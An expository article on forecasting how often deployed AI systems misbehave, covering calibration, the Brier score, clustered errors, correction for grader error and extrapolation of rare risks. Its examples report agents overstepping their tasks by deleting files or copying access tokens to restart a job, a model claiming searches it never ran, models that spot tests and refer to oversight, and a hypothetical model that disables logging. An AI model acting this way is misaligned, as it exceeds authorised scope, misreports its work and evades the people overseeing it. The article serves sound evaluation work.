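# Calibrated forecasts of AI system behaviour from dependent, drifting and self-influenced data

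## What calibration means and which assumptions deployment data break

A forecast of an AI system's behaviour gives the probability that the system will do something, such as the probability that a coding agent will delete a file its user never mentioned. Such forecasts are calibrated when events happen about as often as the forecasts imply, so that roughly 2% of the events given a probability of 2% occur. Meteorologists worked out much of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s for rain, which does not depend on the forecast. But the people who forecast an AI system's behaviour often also run the system, and they change it, restrict it and choose which of its actions are checked.

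The forecaster is the person, team or algorithm that assigns the probabilities. The system is the AI model together with its tools, prompts and safeguards, as deployed. The context is all the input available to the system when it acts, including the conversation so far.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent, an AI model that edits files and executes commands for a programmer. The agent handles 10,000 sessions a month, 25 from each of 400 users. The company wants the probability that a session next month will contain a change outside the task the user authorised. Coding agents do make such changes, which *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls overeager actions. For example, an agent given a harmless request also deletes unrelated files or wipes an old backup of credentials. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo,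 2026) cites a case that OpenAI reported about its model GPT-5.6 Sol. A user asked only that a job be kept alive, and the model copied access tokens to a remote machine to restart the job.

Developers need an estimate of how often a model will misbehave in use when they decide whether to release it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) of OpenAI argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release tests provide little evidence of this rate, because they cover too few uses and favour hard cases. If developers publish the estimate before release, outside auditors can also compare it with what happens afterwards. For regulators, Chan proposes "prediction evaluations" in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI. The developer sees one set of test results and must predict the results of a second set without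 running it. If the predictions are poor, the regulator has reason to trust the developer's safety claims less and to demand more testing. Chan concedes that a developer might gain the same confidence by running more tests. That is true only if somebody can say how test results relate to behaviour in use, which is the skill prediction evaluations measure.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that predictability should take priority over performance. It compares six self-driving systems that each succeed 62.5% of the time. One fails mostly on winding roads, so its passengers can know when not to travel, while another fails in no discernible pattern.

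### Calibration, informativeness and the Brier score

A probability forecast is a number $p_i$ between 0 and 1, issued before the forecaster learns the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, defines calibration for a set of events as equality of two sums:

$$\sum_i p_i = \sum_i y_i$$

The stricter and more common definition requires this equality within each group of events that received the same forecast. In practice, forecasters hope for approximate equality. If the company gives each of its 10,000 sessions a 2% probability of containing an unauthorised change, calibration means that about 200 of them contain one. Calibration is always a property of a set of forecasts, because the outcome of a single session can neither confirm nor refute a forecast of 2%.

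A calibrated forecast can also be useless. Suppose that 8,000 of the sessions are routine bug fixes, in which the agent makes an unauthorised change 1% of the time, and 2,000 involve servers and databases, where it does so 6% of the time. The overall rate is then 2%, or 200 sessions out of 10,000. A forecaster who always says "2%" is calibrated, and so is one who says "1%" or "6%" depending on the task. Suppose also that a human review costs $10 and catches every unauthorised change, and that each uncaught change costs $200. A review then pays for itself whenever the probability of such a change exceeds 5%. If the company uses the constant forecast, it reviews nothing and loses $40,000 a month. If it uses the forecast that distinguishes the two kinds of work, it spends $20,000 reviewing the 2,000 riskier sessions and loses $16,000 on the rest, for a total of $36,000. Forecasts are informative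 to the extent that they separate the cases in which the event is likely from those in which it is not.

The Brier score puts both properties into one number. It is the mean squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, and lower is better:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

*Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts Brier's remark that forecasters could not game his score. A forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ but reports $p$ expects a score of $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, which is smallest when $p = q$.

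An example with ten of the agent's sessions shows how the score works. Five sessions look routine and five look risky. The agent oversteps in one of the routine sessions and three of the risky ones. Three forecasters had assigned probabilities in advance.

| Forecaster | Forecast for the routine five | Forecast for the risky five | Miscalibration | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
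| Constant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Careful | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Overconfident | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

The two middle columns of results come from a standard decomposition, which *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) sets out. The Brier score equals miscalibration, minus resolution, plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is the mean squared gap between each forecast and the frequency of the event among sessions with that forecast. It is called "reliability" in the literature, although a high value is bad. Resolution is the mean squared gap between those frequencies and the overall frequency, so it measures how informative the forecasts are. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event was, so forecasts can't affect it. Here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

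The constant and overconfident forecasters have the same Brier score for different reasons. The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about which sessions are risky. The overconfident forecaster sorts the sessions as well as the careful one does, but its probabilities are too extreme. Reporting only the Brier score hides this difference, and reporting only calibration hides even more. In the rain example in *Calibeating* (2022), a forecaster who is right every day and one who says 50% every day are both calibrated, though their Brier scores are 0 and 1/4.

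### What i.i.d. and exchangeable data buy

The obvious forecast of next month's rate is last month's rate. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, lists the conditions this requires. The tasks must be independent draws from one fixed pattern of use, the system must keep the same configuration and start each task afresh, and whoever judges the outcomes must do so correctly. The outcomes are then independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), like tosses of one biased coin. Each comes from the same distribution and, once that distribution is known, carries no information about the others.

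For such data the observed frequency approaches the true probability $p$, and the typical error, the standard error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 unauthorised changes in 10,000 sessions, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 2.3%. The standard error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of sessions, so halving it takes four times as many sessions. Next month's count will also vary by chance, by about the same amount. Allowing for both, the company could expect between about 160 and 240 such sessions next month, and the count would fall outside a range calculated this way about one month in twenty.

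A somewhat weaker assumption, exchangeability, often suffices. Observations are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Suppose the company shuffles reports on its 10,000 sessions and an auditor draws them one at a time without replacement. Each unauthorised change the auditor finds makes the next one slightly less likely, so the draws are not independent, but they are still exchangeable because the shuffle made every order equally likely.

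The difference disappears for sequences that could continue forever. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, explain this with an urn of white and coloured balls in unknown proportion. If the forecaster thinks the order of the draws is irrelevant, a theorem of Bruno de Finetti implies that the frequency of white balls converges to a limit with probability one. The forecaster does not know this limit beforehand but learns about it from every draw. The draws have the same distribution as if somebody had first picked a proportion at random and then drawn i.i.d. from an urn with that proportion, so past frequency is a guide to future frequency.

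Calibration carries over from past to future under similar conditions. Höltgen considers a large population of forecasts and all possible samples of size $d$ from it, and measures the average error as the mean of $p_i - y_i$. Fewer than $\exp(-d\epsilon^2/2)$ of the samples have an average error that exceeds the population's by $\epsilon$ or more, and the same bound holds for samples that fall short by as much. If a method's forecasts are too high by 0.2 on average, fewer than 0.4% of samples of 500 will show an average error below 0.05. The bound is of little use to the company because it ignores how rare the event is. For samples of 10,000 sessions, it guarantees only that fewer than 61% are off by one percentage point or more in a given direction. It also assumes exchangeability, because it treats past and future as samples from one population.

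The company can therefore ask whether a forecaster would lose anything useful if someone shuffled the sessions in its log and deleted the dates and user names.

### Four ways the agent's log fails

The user names matter because sessions from one user resemble each other. The same person brings the same codebase and the same way of giving instructions to all 25. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding-agent sessions for misalignment, meaning a breakdown that made the developer object or correct the agent. After a session with misalignment, the next session in the same repository also had some with probability 0.519, compared with 0.336 after a session without. Some of the gap may only reflect that certain repositories are harder than others, but the cause doesn't matter for the error bar.

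Chat logs have the same structure. In one set of 36,410 conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, *RAW* (2026) traced 92.9% to IP addresses that appear more than once. If the outcomes of two sessions from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the standard correction in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reduces the company's 10,000 sessions to the equivalent of about 2,900 independent ones, and the interval widens to between 1.5% and 2.5%. If all of a user's sessions turn out alike, each user counts as a single observation (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024), so the company has 400 observations and an interval from 0.6% to 3.4%.

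Dependence does not bias the estimate, but drift changes the quantity being estimated. Drift is change over time in the contexts, in the system, or in how the system responds to a given context. Suppose the share of server and database work rises from 20% to 40% as users come to trust the agent. The agent still oversteps in 1% of bug fixes and 6% of server and database sessions, but its overall rate rises from 2% to 3%, well outside the interval that the i.i.d. formula gave. A longer log of the old mix would only have narrowed the interval around the old rate. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the contexts change while behaviour in each context stays the same.

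The system changes too. Zhao lists model weights, system prompts, retrieval, filters and routing among the things that can alter an AI service, and an operator may adjust any of these without announcing a new version. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category of misbehaviour, rates varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. They warn that changes to the system prompt and other adjustments confound the comparison. Forecasters still have to account for these adjustments, because operators will keep making them.

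Third, the organisation making the forecast also decides which outcomes are recorded. Suppose a monitor flags 1,000 of a month's 10,000 sessions, and reviewers read only those and find unauthorised changes in 120. The number of sessions with unauthorised changes that month could be anything from 120 to 9,120, and no statistical method can narrow that range without an assumption about the 9,000 sessions nobody read. Tang and colleagues have a similar problem because their method counts a failure only when the developer objects in the conversation. It misses failures that developers repair without comment, which is more likely to happen with small coding errors than with overreach.

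Decisions can alter outcomes as well as hide them. If the forecaster gives database work a probability of 6%, the company may require human approval for it, and the rate may fall to 1%. The forecast then looks six times too high, although it may have been right for database work without approvals. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, concludes more generally that a forecaster can follow every rule of probability, relative to a model of the world, and still have no basis for claims about frequencies in the world itself. Even correct forecasts do not guarantee a stable rate. If the company alternates between strict and loose permissions, and each period lasts twice as long as the one before, the running average never settles, even though a forecaster who knows the schedule gives the right probability for every session.

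If the company tests the agent under controlled conditions to avoid these problems, the agent may react to the test itself. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether transcripts of that model's behaviour came from a test or from real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This shows only that the tests are recognisable, but in the alignment tests the model's own reasoning also referred to the oversight process in 62% to 76% of samples, compared with 0.12% in real use.

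A test can mislead even when the system does not suspect it is being tested. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the agent had permission to touch. The rate of overeager actions was 0.0% when the permissions were spelled out and 17.1% when they were not. They attribute the difference to the agent checking its actions against the written list instead of inferring the limits for itself. Real users seldom write such a list, so a company that tested with one would have forecast a rate of zero, which is too low for ordinary use.

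### What can take the place of i.i.d.

If sessions depend on each other only through the user, the company can treat the 400 users as independent groups and calculate the error from the number of groups. If behaviour drifts, the company can assume a limit on how fast, and give old sessions less weight or discard them. If only the mix of tasks changes, the company need only assume that behaviour within each context is stable, and can then reweight the old rates to fit the new mix. A Bayesian forecaster can instead assume realisability, which means that the true process is among the hypotheses given a prior probability above zero. The data may then be dependent and changing, as long as one of those hypotheses describes how. Some randomised methods require no assumptions about the data and achieve calibration even against an opponent who picks the outcomes knowing all past forecasts. However,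 Höltgen notes that such methods often end up near the base rate, with forecasts too coarse to guide a decision about any one session.

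## Defining the event and counting how much evidence a log contains

A forecast of 2% is checkable only if two people who read the same log would get roughly the same count. The company therefore has to define the event, the unit it counts, the period, the population of contexts and how it will label outcomes before it looks at next month's sessions.

### What exactly the forecast says

"Unauthorised change" is too vague to count. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, define a similar event precisely, for agents that test the security of computer systems and have instructions to stay within stated limits. In one of their tasks, an agent with an ordinary user's login must find out whether that login gives access to a restricted helpdesk ticket. It may request the ticket, but it may not reassign the ticket to itself, which would also reveal the contents. Each command or request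 $k$ that the agent issues either breaks the rules ($y_k = 1$) or does not ($y_k = 0$), and the whole run is a violation if any of them does:

$$Y = \max_k y_k$$

A forbidden request counts even if the server returns an error, but reasoning about making one does not. The company can use the same rule for its sessions once it has decided what counts as a change, such as whether to include a temporary file that the agent later deletes.

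The choice of unit can change the rate by a large factor. Williams and colleagues count assistant turns, each of which is one response by the model. In GPT-5.4's traffic they found 35.2 cases per 100,000 turns of "calculator hacking", in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. If every conversation had 20 turns, the same rate per turn could mean that anywhere from 0.035% of conversations were affected, if the problem occurred in every turn of those conversations, to 0.70%, if it never occurred twice in the same conversation.

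Published results sometimes leave the unit unclear. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response more harmful than a reference refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can therefore calculate a rate per prompt but not per response, even though users see individual responses. The right unit depends on the decision. A company that wants to know how many customers it may have to compensate should count users, and one that wants to know how often its training produces a flawed model should count model versions.

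For the period, Williams and colleagues chose the two weeks from day 7 to day 21 after release. Their population was ChatGPT conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data. It left out business customers, the coding product Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts could be accurate for the included traffic and still wrong for the rest. (Outcomes that are missing because the operator blocked or never reviewed an action raise a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

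The labelling procedure should stay the same from the forecast to the final count. Otherwise the rate might fall only because the company changed its grader, the model or person that decides whether the event occurred. Williams and colleagues wrote a grading prompt for each type of misbehaviour and used it unchanged on both the simulated and the real conversations. Their forecasts are therefore about how often these graders will flag a turn. Such a forecast can be calibrated even if the grader is often wrong, but it does not give a regulator the rate of the misbehaviour itself.

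The grader also has to see enough of the conversation. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied a deployed food-ordering agent using generated conversations. In one, the customer asks for the total, asks two questions about coffee, and then says to confirm the order. To tell whether the agent confirmed the right order, a grader must look several turns back. In a batch of 100 conversations, the automated check flagged none, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The AI judge's failure to notice defects was only part of the cause. It often described such defects in its notes, but the check that could block a release did not use the judge's output and responded only to crashes and a few fixed rules.

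### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose an event occurs in 35 of every 100,000 turns, about the rate of calculator hacking. The grader flags 80% of real cases (its sensitivity) and 0.1% of harmless turns (its false-positive rate). In 100,000 turns, it flags 28 of the 35 real cases and about 100 of the 99,965 harmless turns, for a total of about 128 flags. About 78% of these flags are false, and the total is almost four times the number of real cases.

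If the forecaster knows both error rates, the correction takes two lines of algebra. Let $\theta$ be the true rate, $s$ the sensitivity, $a$ the false-positive rate and $f$ the fraction of turns flagged. Flags come either from real events or from harmless turns, so

$$f = s\theta + a(1-\theta), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \theta = \frac{f-a}{s-a}$$

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) take this formula from Rogan and Gladen's 1978 work on medical screening. Here it gives (0.00128 − 0.001)/0.799, or 35 per 100,000.

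Small errors in the assumed false-positive rate change the estimate a lot because the numerator subtracts that rate. With the same flags, an assumed rate of 0.09% gives about 48 per 100,000, 0.11% gives about 22, and 0.13% gives a negative estimate. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less, since values of 70% and 90% give 40 and 31 per 100,000.

Lee and colleagues also derive the variance of the corrected estimate. If the grader labels $n$ turns, and people have checked its work on $m_0$ harmless turns and $m_1$ real events, then

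$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{(s-a)^2}\left[\frac{f(1-f)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_1}\right]$$

When $\theta$ is tiny, the last term almost vanishes and the middle one keeps nearly its full weight. With 700,000 graded turns, 10,000 checked harmless turns and 100 checked events, the standard error is 40 per 100,000, which is more than the rate itself. The middle term accounts for 98% of the variance. People would have to check about 230,000 harmless turns to reduce the standard error to 10 per 100,000.

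Having people read the flags takes far less work. The 700,000 turns would produce about 900 flags, of which about 196 would be real. Dividing 196 by the sensitivity of 0.8 gives 245 events, or 35 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 3. The estimate no longer depends on the false-positive rate, but it now depends entirely on sensitivity, which is hard to measure because the events a grader misses are hard to find. Caldwell and colleagues could find some of them because they hid a secret code behind each boundary, so an agent that returned the code must have crossed it. When they audited their AI judge, its only errors were false alarms. It had missed none of 36 violations, though that result is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 8%.

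Both methods assume that the grader's error rates are the same in the log as in the sample that people checked. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrects results for 65,704 pairs of reviews of scientific papers using a false-positive rate from 94 pairs. The checked sample contained no pairs in which humans had written both reviews, so the paper had to assume the same error rates for those pairs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that reusing a grader's measured error rates for a new model requires the same kind of assumption. This is risky for rare events, because a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.10% to 0.11% would look like a rise of more than a third in the misbehaviour.

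The correction also needs error rates in the same unit as the forecast. If the company's grader wrongly flags 0.1% of turns and a session has 20 turns, it will flag about 2% of sessions without unauthorised changes. That is the same as the percentage of all sessions that the company thinks contain such changes. If the grader never flags anything, as in the food-ordering study, both $s$ and $a$ are zero and the formula becomes 0/0. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no correction can then recover the true rate.

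### Sessions from the same user

The correction for similarity between one user's sessions, which reduced the company's log to the equivalent of about 2,900 independent ones, is easy to derive. Suppose each outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, each user has $m$ sessions, and any two sessions of one user have correlation $\rho$. The variance of a user's total is the sum of $m$ variances and $m(m-1)$ covariances:

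$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

If different users are independent, their variances add up, and the mean of all $n$ sessions has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho]$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish introduced in 1965. Dividing $n$ by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give an equally precise estimate. For the agent, $m = 25$ and $\rho = 0.1$ give a design effect of 3.4 and an effective sample size of 10,000/3.4, or about 2,940. Further sessions from the same 400 users add less and less, and the effective sample size can never exceed 400/0.1 = 4,000.

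When users differ in how much they use the agent, *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) suggests replacing $m$ with the average number of sessions per user. That works if the differences are small. But suppose 40 heavy users have 205 sessions each and 360 light users have 5 each. The average is still 25, but repeating the derivation with unequal groups gives a design effect of 17.8, so the log's 10,000 sessions contain only as much evidence as about 560 independent ones.

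The same arithmetic explains why running a poor grader repeatedly does not fix it. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had seven models grade the same items ten times each. On the main part of their benchmark, the correlation between repeated gradings of the same item ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten gradings provided only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Using different models helps somewhat, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that a panel of nine judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges.

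The company does not need to know $\rho$ to calculate an honest standard error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors, which come straight from the data. The forecaster subtracts the overall rate $\bar y$ from each outcome, adds up the results for each user $c$, squares those totals and sums them:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (y_{i,c}-\bar y)\Big)^2}$$

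The positive and negative terms mostly cancel before the squaring if a user's outcomes are unrelated, but the total is large if the outcomes are alike. The table shows three ways 200 sessions with unauthorised changes could be distributed among the 400 users. The i.i.d. formula gives a standard error of 0.14 percentage points for all three.

| Users with unauthorised changes | Such sessions per affected user | Clustered standard error (percentage points) | 95% interval for the rate |
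|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 0.10 | 1.8% to 2.2% |
| 40 | 5 | 0.30 | 1.4% to 2.6% |
| 8 | 25 | 0.70 | 0.6% to 3.4% |

The adjustment is often large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error for one of Anthropic's models was three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. The method allows any pattern of dependence within a user but assumes independence between users. If 100 of the 400 accounts belong to one firm with a shared codebase, those 100 should be treated as a single group.

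### Small samples and logs without failures

Clustered standard errors also need many groups, because they assume that the average over groups is roughly normally distributed. The usual alternative for small samples is the beta-binomial model. It gives each user their own rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1) with mean $p$, the overall rate. Given that rate, the user's sessions are independent. The beta distribution has parameters $ps$ and $(1-p)s$, where $s$ now sets the spread and equals $(1-\rho)/\rho$. For the agent, $\rho = 0.1$ gives $s = 9$.

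The company can check the beta-binomial model against its log. With an overall rate of 2%, the model predicts that about 312 of the 400 users will have no unauthorised change in a month. If all sessions were independent, the expected number would be about 241.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested different intervals on simulated data with a known true rate. They measured coverage, the fraction of intervals that contain that rate, on samples of 3, 10, 30 and 100 observations. Even with 100 independent observations, the standard 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. For grouped data, both the standard and the clustered intervals had coverage that was too low in small samples. Of all the methods they tried, only Bayesian intervals from a beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size.

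The comparison somewhat favours the winning method, because a beta-binomial process also generated the data. Bowyer and colleagues varied the distribution of the overall rate and got similar results, but kept the beta distribution for the differences between groups. They accept the standard methods for benchmarks with thousands of questions. But these methods may be unsafe even for a large log if the event is rare, because an estimate based on eight affected users has the problems of a small sample however many sessions the log contains.

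When a log contains no failures, the estimated standard error is zero, with or without clustering, which is plainly wrong. For independent sessions, the forecaster can instead find the failure rate $p$ above which a clean log would be surprising. The probability of no failures in $n$ sessions is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A clean log of 10,000 independent sessions therefore gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. Substituting the effective sample size of 2,940 raises the bound to 0.10%.

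That substitution is only a first approximation, because the design effect matches the variance of the average, whereas the chance of a clean log depends on how the rates are distributed among users. Under the beta-binomial model, a user with $m$ sessions has no failures with probability

$$\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{(1-p)s+i}{s+i}$$

Raising this to the power of 400 and setting the result to 5% gives a bound of 0.06%. If instead a few users have a rate of 10% and everyone else has a rate of zero, the correlation is again about 0.1 but the bound is 0.08%. If each user's sessions all turn out alike, the bound is 3/400, or 0.75%. A log without failures contains no information about which of these assumptions is right, so the forecaster has to take the correlation from a more common behaviour and hope that the rare one is similar. To estimate much lower rates, the forecaster needs other evidence,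 such as the estimated risk of individual queries.

### What one long record can teach

Some logs have no independent groups. If a single agent works on one codebase for months, each session inherits the files and mistakes of earlier sessions. The forecaster can still learn from such a record if the dependence fades with time, which is what mixing conditions require. *Learning the ergodic decomposition* (2014) describes this idea in terms of beliefs, where what a forecaster sees today should not change what the forecaster expects in the far future.

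*Predictive PAC Learning and Process Decompositions* (Shalizi and Kontorovich, 2013) uses a form of mixing called beta-mixing. It compares the probabilities of events from $k$ steps ahead onwards when the whole past is known with their probabilities when it is not. For each possible past, some event has the largest difference between the two probabilities, and the coefficient $\beta(k)$ is the average of that largest difference over possible pasts. The process is beta-mixing if $\beta(k)$ goes to zero as $k$ grows.

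The forecaster can then cut the log into $2m$ blocks of length $a$ and keep every second one, leaving the discarded blocks as gaps. Treating the kept blocks as independent changes the probability of any event defined on them by at most $(m-1)\beta(a)$. A log of 10,000 sessions makes 100 blocks of 100, and the forecaster keeps 50. If $\beta(100)$ is 0.0001, the error is at most half a percentage point, and the log provides about as much evidence as 50 independent blocks. If $\beta(100)$ is 0.01, the error could be 49 points, and the guarantee is useless. The result also requires the process to be stationary, meaning that its probabilities do not change over time. The forecaster has to justify a value for $\beta$ from knowledge of the system, for example that the agent keeps no memory between sessions and that programmers fix most bugs within a week.

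Mixing fails when something stays fixed for the whole record. Shalizi and Kontorovich give the example of a process that produces either all zeros or all ones, with equal probability. Each kind of sequence is mixing on its own, but the combined process is not, because the first digit determines all the others. A record of a million ones contains no information about how often the process would have produced zeros.

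Copies of an AI model share their weights, so they all share any trait that arises in training. Suppose that only some training runs produce a model that disables logging whenever it has administrator access. A million sessions with one model give a million observations of that model but sample the trait only once. The variance formula leads to the same conclusion for a single large group. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) shows that the effective sample size of such a group never exceeds $1/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between any two members. If sharing weights gives any two sessions a correlation of 0.1, a million sessions are worth about ten independent ones for estimating the average over training runs, or just one if the trait decides every outcome.

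Shalizi and Kontorovich argue that this need not worry most forecasters, because they want to know how the present record will continue, not what other records might have looked like. That holds for the company as long as the agent keeps the same weights and the trait has had a chance to show, so in that case the company can use the estimate of 2% with an effective sample size of 2,940. But a new context can bring out a hidden trait in every copy at once. If there is a 1% chance that this will happen next month and make the agent overstep in 30% of sessions, there is a 99% chance of about 200 such sessions and a 1% chance of about 3,000. An interval based on variation between users would not include the second possibility.

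Each time the company trains a new model, the trait may appear or disappear, so the sample size for predicting whether the next version will have it is the number of earlier versions. If none of four earlier versions had the trait, the 95% upper bound on the probability that the fifth will have it is 53%, even if the versions are independent. They may not be independent, because developers often build one version from another.

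## Estimating behaviour too rare to have been seen

Suppose the company tests its agent on 1,000 tasks and the agent never deletes a production database. By the 3/n rule, the rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 deletions in a million sessions. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million tests without a deletion. To forecast such rare events from fewer tests, the company has to learn more from each test than whether the agent failed.

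A query that is harmless on one run may cause a failure on another, because language models generate their outputs partly at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 harmful requests to several models. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next word, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

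### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces a given behaviour. A forecaster can estimate this probability by sampling many answers to the query, or, if the behaviour is one exact sentence, calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive word. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a large deployment.

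The next step is to convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score, using natural logarithms:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

The score rises with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the fraction of queries that score above $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that for a broad class of distributions the logarithm of this fraction is nearly a straight line at high scores:

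$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

$a$ is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that maxima in this class follow. They estimate $a$ and $b$ by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test.

Let $Q(n)$ be the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Then $S(Q(n)) = 1/n$, and

$$\log\frac{1}{n} = aQ(n) + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q(n) = -\frac{\log n + b}{a}$$

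The paper prints $\log n - b$ in the last formula, but the minus sign appears to be an error. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign. The forecaster then converts the score back into a probability, $\exp(-\exp(-Q(n)))$.

Suppose the top elicitation probability is 0.0001 in 100 queries and 0.001 in 1,000. The line through these two points has $a \approx -8.0$ and $b \approx -22.4$. Each tenfold increase in $n$ along this line multiplies $-\log p$ by the same factor. Here $-\log p$ falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75, so the next two values are 5.18 and 3.89. The forecast top elicitation probability is therefore about 0.0056 in 10,000 queries and 0.021 in 100,000. The formula with the printed sign would give 0.98 for 10,000 queries.

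### Three kinds of risk

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among $n$ queries. Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, so it measures how common the queries are that cause the behaviour routinely. Aggregate risk is the probability of at least one failure when the model answers each of $n$ queries once:

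$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

To forecast it, they draw $n$ elicitation probabilities at random, taking ordinary values from the test and extreme ones from the line.

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single query is very risky. If the line in the example held for all queries, the average elicitation probability would be about 7.7 in a million. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would have only about a 2% chance of causing a failure, but the chance of at least one failure across all of them would be 54%. The expected number of failures would be the average probability multiplied by the number of queries, or 0.77.

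The table shows the example's values and the errors that Jones and colleagues found in their tests of misuse. Each error is the average absolute difference between the base-10 logarithms of forecast and outcome, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten. They also tested a log-normal fit, which matches a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Error, Gumbel-tail | Error, log-normal |
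|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 2.1% in 100,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | One query in 6.6 million exceeds 10% | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 54% in 100,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, and measured the responses of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then checked the forecasts against their measurements. The Gumbel-tail forecasts underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. Underestimates matter because they give a developer false confidence.

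The Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Most of these misses must have involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute errors were all below 0.02. The paper also reports that 86% of misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten in one setting, where 900 queries were used to make predictions for 90,000. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, repeats the 86% figure.

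The method produces a single estimate with no interval. A forecaster could derive an interval from this record and say, with about 72% confidence, that the worst-query risk in the example is between 0.2% and 21%. But that confidence is justified only if the new queries and behaviour resemble those in the experiments.

Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although many other sentences would be just as harmful. In a smaller test that allowed for other wordings, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. The average log error was only 0.17, but they limited the test to topics where no elicitation probability in a sample of 100 queries had reached 0.5. In a separate experiment on misaligned choices, such as seeking power, the average absolute error was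 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit.

### When the line is wrong

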